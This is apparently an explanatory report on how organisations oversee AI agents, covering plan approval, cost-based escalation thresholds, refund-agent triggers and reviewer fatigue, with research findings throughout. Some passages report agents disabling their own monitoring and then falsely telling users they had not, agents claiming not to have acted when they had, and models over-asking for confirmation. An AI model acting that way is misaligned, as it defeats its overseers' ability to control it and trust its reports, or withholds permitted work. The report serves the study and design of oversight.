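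The conclusion follows for the role that Anthropic tested, but that role was a bad one because each tester saw isolated commands while trying to get something else done, like the clerk with a one-line summary and an Approve button. Nobody compared the check with a person who sees three requests a day, each with its consequences spelled out. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The evidence is good enough to stop asking people to approve routine commands, but it is much weaker for unusual or irreversible ones.

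### Why plans may draw more scrutiny

A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A command to delete a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on what is in the folder, and the user may not be able to tell which from the command alone. Users also see plans before the work starts, when changing course takes little work, and they see far fewer plans than single actions. Any of these differences could make people read plans more carefully.

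But people could reject a far larger share of plans than of commands without reading the plans any more carefully. Suppose users notice three-quarters of the objectionable plans and three-quarters of the objectionable commands, and never object by mistake. If 52% of plans and 4% of commands are objectionable, users will reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, and the whole difference will come from the quality of what the agent proposes.

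Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, because Anthropic's "No, keep planning" option lets users tell the agent what to change. Many of the rejected plans may have been acceptable drafts that the user wanted to improve. Users also generally turn on plan mode themselves, so those who see plans are disproportionately people who wanted to think about one.

Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't include plans with planted errors, so they don't show what share of dangerous plans people catch. A fair test would plant the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in an approval prompt for others. Organisations can also plant errors like this in routine testing.

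A careless plan approval can do more damage than a careless command approval. The first option on Claude Code's plan menu is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which both approves the plan and removes most later prompts. If the plan contains a mistake, the user has authorised every step that follows from it.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where all three researchers also worked. The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They also planned with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed what it had produced.

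Planning took effort. One developer had learned not to go "completely hands-off", because an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one elsewhere hours later. Developers split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. When an agent's plan kept missing the point, one of them wrote the core of the code by hand and gave it to the agent to build on.

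Participants in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent live, and most never sought out its reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick, so the finding may not hold for an agent that runs all night. Intervening midway didn't always help. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, and preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

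The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, but their trust in plans could weaken that review. Several judged the result by the quality of the plan, although an agent can write a sensible plan and then depart from it. Developers also deferred to the agent where they knew least. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

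*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found developers putting more effort into the plan to have less to supervise later. Some kept the plan in view while working instead of relying on the agent to remember it. Others had several agents help with a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which is a reason not to rely on milestones alone. Both papers describe what developers do or prefer, and neither shows that these habits catch more errors.

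A much larger set of records suggests that people move away from single approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

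Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That may be right, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. But a user who has switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer monitoring. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, and an AI model classified the reasons for interruptions. The study did not measure how many errors users failed to interrupt.

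### The form of the request

An organisation can change the form of a request as well as its subject, for example by having people record their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, which is known as anchoring. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for features that make a person think before accepting an AI's answer.

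*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early study, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI when people make decisions with its help. Dhanorkar and colleagues place it among controlled studies that mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so the result is a good reason to try the method but doesn't reliably predict how much it will help a working programmer. The method also suits reviewing plans better than approving single commands, because a person can write down how they would solve a problem before opening the agent's plan, but nobody will do so before each of forty commands.

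An agent can also ask users to choose between approaches. In Anthropic's autonomy study, this was the most common reason Claude Code stopped by itself, accounting for 35% of those stops, compared with 11% for requests for approval before an action. Users can't answer such a question with a reflexive yes, and their answer changes what happens next, which is part of what makes someone a decision-maker. They can still pick the first option without thinking, and the agent may have left out the best one, so the request should allow "neither" as an answer.

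Auto mode discourages this kind of request. Anthropic's documentation says it nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. An organisation that wants its staff to make these choices has to write that into the instructions.

People can also review a finished batch. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning. Somebody still has to review and accept a pull request before its changes take effect. The reviewer can see how the parts fit together and run tests on the whole. But unfamiliar code is slow to review, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed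 something else.

Batch review comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent. The engineers in Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published to promote auto mode, still keep the approval of some actions for themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews each comment on a colleague's code before the agent posts it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action manually.

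Reserved actions like these can be rare. Anthropic used an AI model to estimate that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. The model did not have access to the wider systems in which the agents worked, so an organisation should make its own list of reserved actions.

### From forty prompts to three decisions

Suppose a fault in the retailer's payment software has charged some customers twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault, refund the extra charges and email the customers. If the agent had to ask for approval before every action, the programmer might get forty requests.

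| Action | Prompts | In the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | 19 | Programmer reviews all the edits as one batch |
| Run tests or search a copy of the payment records | 15 | Automated check |
| Look up documentation online | 4 | Automated check |
| Refund the extra charges | 1 | Reserved for the programmer |
| Email the customers | 1 | Reserved for the programmer |

The new design begins with the plan. Before opening it, the programmer writes down that a double charge should mean two payments for the same order number. The agent's plan lists that rule and an alternative, two payments of the same amount from the same card within ten minutes. The alternative would catch duplicates that the software had filed under separate order numbers, but it would also lead to refunds for people who deliberately bought the same gift twice. The programmer chooses the first rule and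 asks for a list of the other suspicious payments so that somebody can check them individually.

The plan also lists the files that the agent expects to change. The agent works on a copy of the system, without the passwords for live payments or email, so it can't take either reserved action by mistake. If it needs to change a file outside the list, it has to return to the programmer with a revised plan and a reason. Otherwise, 38 of the 40 actions go ahead without interrupting the programmer.

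When the agent has finished, the programmer compares the edits and test results with the plan, because the plan only shows what the agent intended. The programmer then gets the request to refund the charges, which lists the number of payments, the total, the largest amounts and the names of any customers who appear more than once. The programmer can approve all the refunds, remove some or stop. The request to send the email comes last, once the refunds have gone through, and shows the text and recipients.

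Deciding on the plan and the reserved actions probably takes longer than approving each action. Forty prompts at five seconds each would take just over three minutes, whereas ten minutes on the plan and five on each of the two reserved actions would take twenty, not counting time spent on edits. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be and how many such requests the programmer has to handle. But the programmer now considers the refund request as one of three decisions rather than as the thirty-ninth prompt in a row.

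The programmer could still choose the wrong rule, and all 38 automatic actions would then apply it correctly. The refund request is the last chance to notice the mistake. A total of €14,800 wouldn't reveal it, but a few sample orders might, if one shows a customer who bought two identical gifts and received both.

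## Setting an escalation threshold from the costs of error and review

A mass refund and an email to customers clearly needed the programmer's approval. But most cases are ordinary refunds, and the retailer needs a rule for deciding which ones are worth a person's time.

### The basic rule

Suppose a review costs €5 in staff time and a wrong refund costs €100 on average. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, *c* the cost of a review and *w* the cost of a wrong action. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If a person reviews the action and always catches an error, the cost is *c*. The review is therefore worth paying for when

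*c* < (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

With these figures the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. When the agent is 90% likely to be right, acting alone costs €10 on average, so the €5 review is worth paying for. At 98%, acting alone costs €2 on average, which is less than the review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would be the same for a €50 review and a €1,000 error.

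*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Chow's "reject option" lets a classifier decline to answer. If an error costs 1, the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below 1 minus the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of this threshold the probability falls. If declining costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the classifier should answer at both 0.88 and 0.96.

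Chow's rule does not account for who receives the case. In a later approach called learning to defer, the system also learns from the expert's record. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train one function to make predictions and another to choose between the system and the expert, using samples of the expert's decisions. Such a system can learn to keep a case that the expert would probably get wrong too.

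### When the reviewer misses errors

The basic rule assumes a reviewer who catches everything. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong actions and never refuses a right one. Escalating now costs *c* plus the errors that still get through, which come to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *w*. Comparing this with the cost of acting alone gives a new threshold:

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*d* × *w*)

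The threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94 if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and to about 0.63 if the reviewer catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked planted dangerous commands. The table gives the net saving from reviewing 100 cases with each reviewer.

| Probability that the agent is right | Wrong actions in 100 cases | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
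|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | −€50 | −€432 |
| 90% | 10 | €400 | −€364 |
| 80% | 20 | €1,300 | −€228 |
| 60% | 40 | €3,100 | €44 |

Inattentive review is worth €5 only for very doubtful cases. If a retailer sets its threshold at 0.94 but its reviewers approve cases without checking them, it is paying for protection it doesn't get.

It could respond by escalating less, but the table also shows the value of a better job design. At 80%, the attentive reviewer prevents €1,528 more in losses per 100 cases than the inattentive one. Even if careful reviews cost €12 each, they would save €600 overall.

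Careless reviews may also cost less than €5. If a glance costs €0.50, the threshold for the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors rises to 0.96, so glancing at nearly every case seems worthwhile only if the catch rate stays the same as the volume grows. It probably won't, because long queues tire people and most of the extra cases are fine. The retailer therefore has to choose the threshold and the reviewer's job together, then measure the catch rate at the volume that the threshold produces.

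Wrongful refusals lower the threshold further. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of correct actions and each refusal costs *k*, the threshold becomes (*dw* − *c*)/(*dw* + *fk*). The overly suspicious reviewer from the earlier refund table caught every error but also refused 18 of 98 good refunds. If each wrongful refusal costs €20 in complaints and lost business, the threshold for that reviewer is about 0.92 instead of 0.95.

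### The thresholds already inside AI models

All of these formulas need a value for *p*. The obvious source is the agent's own estimate, but that works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. If the agent overstates its chances by ten points, a threshold of 0.95 will let through cases where its true chance of being right is only 0.85.

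*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models from four families decide whether to escalate. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for driverless cars, was a secondary check. The correct answers came from real human decisions.

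Each model usually received a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loans. It made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The implicit thresholds ran from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini had the 53% threshold, so it tended to act even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Two models had thresholds above 100%, which means that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. Size and family did not predict a model's threshold, since GPT-5-nano's was 91%.

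None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody told the models in these runs what an error or a review cost. But a retailer that needs a threshold of 0.94 and relies on the model's own judgement could end up with almost any value, and could unknowingly change its escalation policy by switching models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the hints. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 pairings of model and case type. Averaging across case types can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

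Two models were then told that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Given that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model followed this rule.

| Change to the model's instructions or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| States the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allows more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
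| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked better still. After training on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

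So the training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. The retailer can apply the rule with one line of ordinary software. Getting a trustworthy *p* is the hard part, and the best source is probably the agent's record on similar refunds that somebody has checked, rather than the agent's own estimate.

### Whether agents know when to ask

Predicting a loan decision takes one step, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks and removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated person for this information.

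Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The design exaggerates the drop, because an agent that asks about three of four gaps fails the task, just like one that asks about none. The share of gaps each model asked about is more informative. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%.

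In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking a question. Training can help. When they rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

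The models were no more careful when a task involved an action that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it hadn't.

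Stronger models released since then may do better, but the retailer can't assume that an upgrade will help. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had improved at completing tasks but become worse at holding back. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when an agent should hand a task to a stronger model as its estimate of success changes, and likewise finds that the method depends on calibration. It leaves open whether current models' signals are good enough.

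### Why confidence cannot be the only trigger

Better calibration would not solve everything, because *p* is the wrong quantity for some decisions and a hopeless one to estimate for others.

Probabilities are hard to estimate for unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports more than one answer, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only how to tell categories apart, so their confidence scores can reveal ambiguity but not novelty. A classifier trained on card payments may be 99% confident about a refund to a type of digital wallet that was not in its training data. Detecting novel cases requires a separate check of how closely each case resembles past ones.

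Rare, very large losses are another difficulty. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that expected performance is a weak guide where unlikely events can account for most of the harm. Their example is Waymo's December 2025 recall over a software fault that could lead its driverless cars to pass stopped school buses. Similarly, the €100 average cost of a wrong refund doesn't show that a single error could empty a customer's account.

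An agent's confidence also has little to do with whether it has permission to act. A clerk can be certain that a customer deserves €2,000 without having the authority to pay it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI that illustrate the problem. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

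Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. ABC News doesn't report how confident the agents were. A confidence threshold would have helped only if they had doubted their reading of the instructions, whereas a rule requiring a person to approve any change to monitoring would apply however confident they were.

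Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose triggers of this kind, based on what an action requires rather than how confident the agent is. The agent should pause when it lacks required information, can't confirm something it is relying on, or has no authorisation for the specific action. They want the organisation's policy to define which actions are high-impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine.

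Writing such rules into the agent's instructions may not be enough. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 simulated situations where the agent should pause and 24 where it had permission to go ahead. With written instructions alone, GPT-4o stopped 83% of the hazardous actions but completed only one of the 24 permitted tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Adding a check outside the agent that intercepted each action raised these figures to 90% and 22 tasks.

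Across all seven models, the outside check stopped 88% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of permitted ones. These figures probably overstate its performance, since the researchers built the situations around the same three gaps that the check looks for. Instructions alone also worked better for some models, including both Gemini models. Still, the retailer can make its payment system reject any refund above €200 that a person hasn't approved, regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

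### A table of triggers for the refund agent

Fixed triggers and a confidence threshold work together. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, tells a person about medium-risk ones as it takes them, and waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. In another AWS example, an agent may renew food benefits without review only if its confidence is at least 92% and the household's income hasn't changed. If the income has changed, the case goes to a caseworker however confident the agent is.

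The retailer could use the following triggers, with the confidence threshold applying to whatever the fixed ones let through.

| Trigger | Rule at the retailer | Why confidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Two orders match the complaint | The agent may guess confidently |
| Money limit | The refund is above €200 | A rare error is expensive |
| Running total | One customer has received €300 in 30 days, or all refunds in an hour exceed €5,000 | Each refund can look fine by itself |
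| New recipient | The money would go to a card that did not make the payment, or the account's email address would change | A thief's request can look normal |
| Irreversible action | The agent would delete an account | Nobody can correct the mistake later |
| Missing authority | The refund is outside the policy, or the action would change a limit, log or alert | Being right is different from having permission |
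| Unfamiliar case | The retailer has fewer than 50 checked refunds of this kind | The agent's record covers other kinds of case |
| Failed check | The payment system has not confirmed the refund after two attempts | The agent cannot tell whether the money has moved |
| Low confidence | *p* is below 1 − *c*/(*d* × *w*) | This is the confidence threshold |

Some triggers don't need to involve staff. If two orders match a complaint, the agent should ask the customer, who knows which one they meant.

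The money limit can come from the same formula as the threshold. If a wrong refund costs the retailer the amount refunded, *w* is the size of the refund. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, the threshold is about 0.86 for a €40 refund and 0.97 for a €200 one. If the agent is right 97% of the time, the limit would be about €185 (5/(0.9 × 0.03)), so €200 is reasonable. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit would be about €556.

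Suppose a customer reports a double charge of €40, the refund would go back to the original card, and similar refunds have been right 95% of the time. No fixed trigger applies and 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.86, so the agent issues the refund. If the customer asks for the money on a different card, the case goes to a person even if the agent is 99% sure.

Reviewing a €5 refund is never worthwhile if the review costs €5, even when the agent is only 60% sure. Customers might work this out and make many small false claims, so the table includes a running total.

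Fixed triggers can also send people too many harmless cases. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and a retailer that adds a trigger after every incident will gradually end up with the same problem. The retailer can test a trigger with the same arithmetic. If one in 200 requests for a new card comes from a thief and the average loss is €1,500, a review that catches 90% of thieves saves €6.75 on average and costs €5. If only one in 1,000 requests comes from a thief, the review saves €1.35, and the retailer should narrow the trigger, perhaps to new cards on accounts whose password has recently changed.

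### Who should own the numbers

The formula has four inputs, and different people at the retailer know them best. The manager of the review team can time reviews to find *c*. The fraud and customer service teams see what happens after a bad refund, so they should estimate *w*, including the cost to the customer. Somebody other than the reviewers should measure *d*, using seeded errors or rechecks. The engineers can calculate *p* from checked cases if somebody outside their team samples them.

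One named manager should then approve the threshold and the fixed triggers, and answer for both the losses and the cost of reviews. A manager whose bonus depends only on the share of refunds handled automatically has a reason to accept a low *w*. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that where to require approval is often a product, legal or operational decision, so engineers shouldn't make it alone. They add that writing rules for hundreds of different tools itself becomes a governance problem. The agent should not be able to edit any of these numbers, and the manager should revise them in light of new test results.

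### When harm has no price

Some errors have no obvious price. If the agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the retailer can't estimate *w* from refund records. It can still use the formula, because only the ratio of the costs matters. To find that ratio, it can ask how many reviews it would be willing to do to prevent one such error. If the answer is 1,000, then *w*/*c* is 1,000, and the threshold is about 0.999 with a reviewer who catches 90% of errors.

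The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the cost of error it implies. If the retailer lets the agent disclose addresses whenever it is 99% sure, and a review costs €5, the retailer is acting as if a wrongful disclosure costs about €556. Few managers would approve that figure in writing. People may disagree about the right figure, but stating the implied one gives them a specific number to discuss.

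Very high thresholds are hard to verify. Even if the agent has handled 1,000 checked cases without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, three times what a threshold of 0.999 allows. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases. Until the retailer has that evidence, it should either send every address disclosure to a person for a decision or bar the agent from disclosing addresses.

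For some harms, even reviewing every case isn't enough. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 requests a year to change an account's email address, and 50 come from thieves. If reviewers see every request and catch 90% of the thefts, five still succeed. If the retailer will tolerate only one a year, moving the threshold won't help, because reviewers already see every request. It needs reviewers who catch 98%, or a process in which a mistake does less damage. It could email the old address and wait 48 hours before making the change, to give the real owner time to object.

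## How reviewer capacity limits what can be escalated

The formula for the escalation threshold uses a review cost of €5, whether the reviewers are idle or have fifty cases waiting. But a team can properly judge only a limited number of cases in a given time, which is its reviewer capacity. Escalating more than that can make the system less safe, because urgent cases wait behind trivial ones and tired reviewers may miss errors they would have caught when fresh.

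Suppose the retailer has four reviewers who can each judge 12 cases an hour, or 48 between them, and its agent takes 1,000 actions an hour. If the agent escalates 4% of its actions, the reviewers get 40 cases an hour and are busy 83% of the time. If it escalates 5%, they get 50 cases an hour, two more than they can handle. At these rates, the backlog grows by 16 cases every eight-hour day.

Delays become serious before the rate reaches 5%. Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a team with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. The table shows average waits from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of five minutes.

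| Share escalated | Cases per hour | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 63% | 1 minute |
| 4% | 40 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 4.5% | 45 | 94% | 17 minutes |
| 4.7% | 47 | 98% | 57 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. At the retailer's volume, those rates would require at least 33 and 25 reviewers, respectively.

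### A bar that moves with the backlog

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models the delay mathematically. When a case arrives, the system either acts or escalates based on the case's risk score. The model tracks how many cases are waiting or under review and how reliable the AI currently is. Reliability can drop suddenly, for example when customers start making a kind of request that the AI handles badly. The same risk score then means a greater chance of error.

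Escalating a case uses a reviewer's time and also makes later cases wait longer. Wang and Rachev call the cost of that extra waiting the shadow price of capacity. If *s* is the shadow price, the retailer's basic rule becomes

*c* + *s* < (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − (*c* + *s*)/*w*

where *c* is still the cost of a review, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *p* the probability that the agent is right. When the team has plenty of time, *s* is close to zero and the threshold stays near 0.95. If a backlog means that one more case causes €10 worth of delay, the threshold falls to 0.85, and a case that the agent is 90% likely to get right no longer goes to a person.

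The bar for escalation, meaning how risky a case must be before a person sees it, rises with the backlog. When the AI becomes less reliable, every unreviewed case becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the bar. But more escalations are probably coming, which is a reason to save the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev show that the bar should fall if the immediate danger outweighs the expected crowding. They think this is typical of fraud and healthcare, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay. It may not hold for small refunds.

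In the paper's simulation of a content moderation service, adjusting the bar for escalation to both backlog and reliability cost 55% less than keeping it fixed. The fixed bar was a weak comparison, though, because its queue averaged only 0.22 cases, so the five reviewers had almost nothing to do. A policy that adjusted only to the backlog cost 4% more than the best one, but its rate of severe errors was 4.65%, compared with 2.54%. The paper gives the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 cases a minute when its own figures multiply to 6, so the exact results deserve little weight.

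In the model, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept from unreviewed cases, which sets the minimum number of cases that people must review at each level of reliability. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds the reviewers' capacity, no threshold can keep risk within the accepted limit without letting the backlog grow indefinitely.

Suppose the retailer needs to escalate 4% of actions in normal conditions, which hold 90% of the time, and 15% when the agent is performing poorly. The reviewers would then receive an average of 51 cases an hour (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 150), more than the 48 they can handle. The team is too small, even though it can keep up in normal conditions. Wang and Rachev conclude that an organisation in this position has to add reviewers or accept less work.

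### When more review catches less

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewers who do. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many ambiguous and disguised ones. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Other reviewers would have labelled some actions differently. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the same actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

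In the simulation, an automated check scores each action and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with every further review, down to a minimum of 20%. After *n* reviews, reliability is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable by the 45th review. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because either the check or the tired reviewer allowed them.

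| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that escalating everything is worse follows directly from that assumption. The best escalation rates also don't show how much to escalate in ordinary work, because the set of actions was deliberately hard and Turan thought a person should approve or block two-thirds of them.

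A smaller example still shows the mechanism. Suppose the retailer gets 100 requests to change an account's email address. Ten come from thieves, and eight of those ten are among the 25 requests with the highest risk scores. A reviewer with Turan's fatigue curve and a capacity of 25 catches all eight if they see only those 25 requests. If they see all 100 in random order, their average reliability is 56%, so they catch between five and six of the ten on average.

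Sorting the queue by risk removes much of the harm from escalating too many cases. If the reviewer sees all 100 but starts with the riskiest 25, they catch the same eight thefts and, on average, 0.8 of the other two. However, only requests that have already arrived can be sorted.

Turan credits these ideas to earlier work on systems that learn to defer to an expert. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that such a system would send every case to one expert if that person outperformed the AI and all the other experts. Their method, DeCCaF, predicts how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%.

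DeCCaF limits how much work each person gets but doesn't model fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that assigns each case based partly on how many the expert has already judged in the session. Its experts were also simulated. They improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse, and start fresh in the next session. FALCON was more accurate than methods that treat experts' performance as constant. This shows that knowing a fatigue curve would help to allocate work, but leaves open what real curves look like.

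### What measured fatigue looks like

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

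But a clinician's number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time. The study compares clinicians rather than testing a change, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision. Still, it suggests the retailer should worry about sending a reviewer the same customer's case three times, as well as about the total number of cases.

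Evidence from breast screening is even less like Turan's curve. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts' cancer detection rate stayed the same as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. An earlier Norwegian study, however, found a small decline in detected cancers over a session. Specialists who choose their own pace and breaks may also sustain their performance better than a clerk who has to keep up with a queue.

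The evidence on code review is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think habit and growing workloads explain this best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

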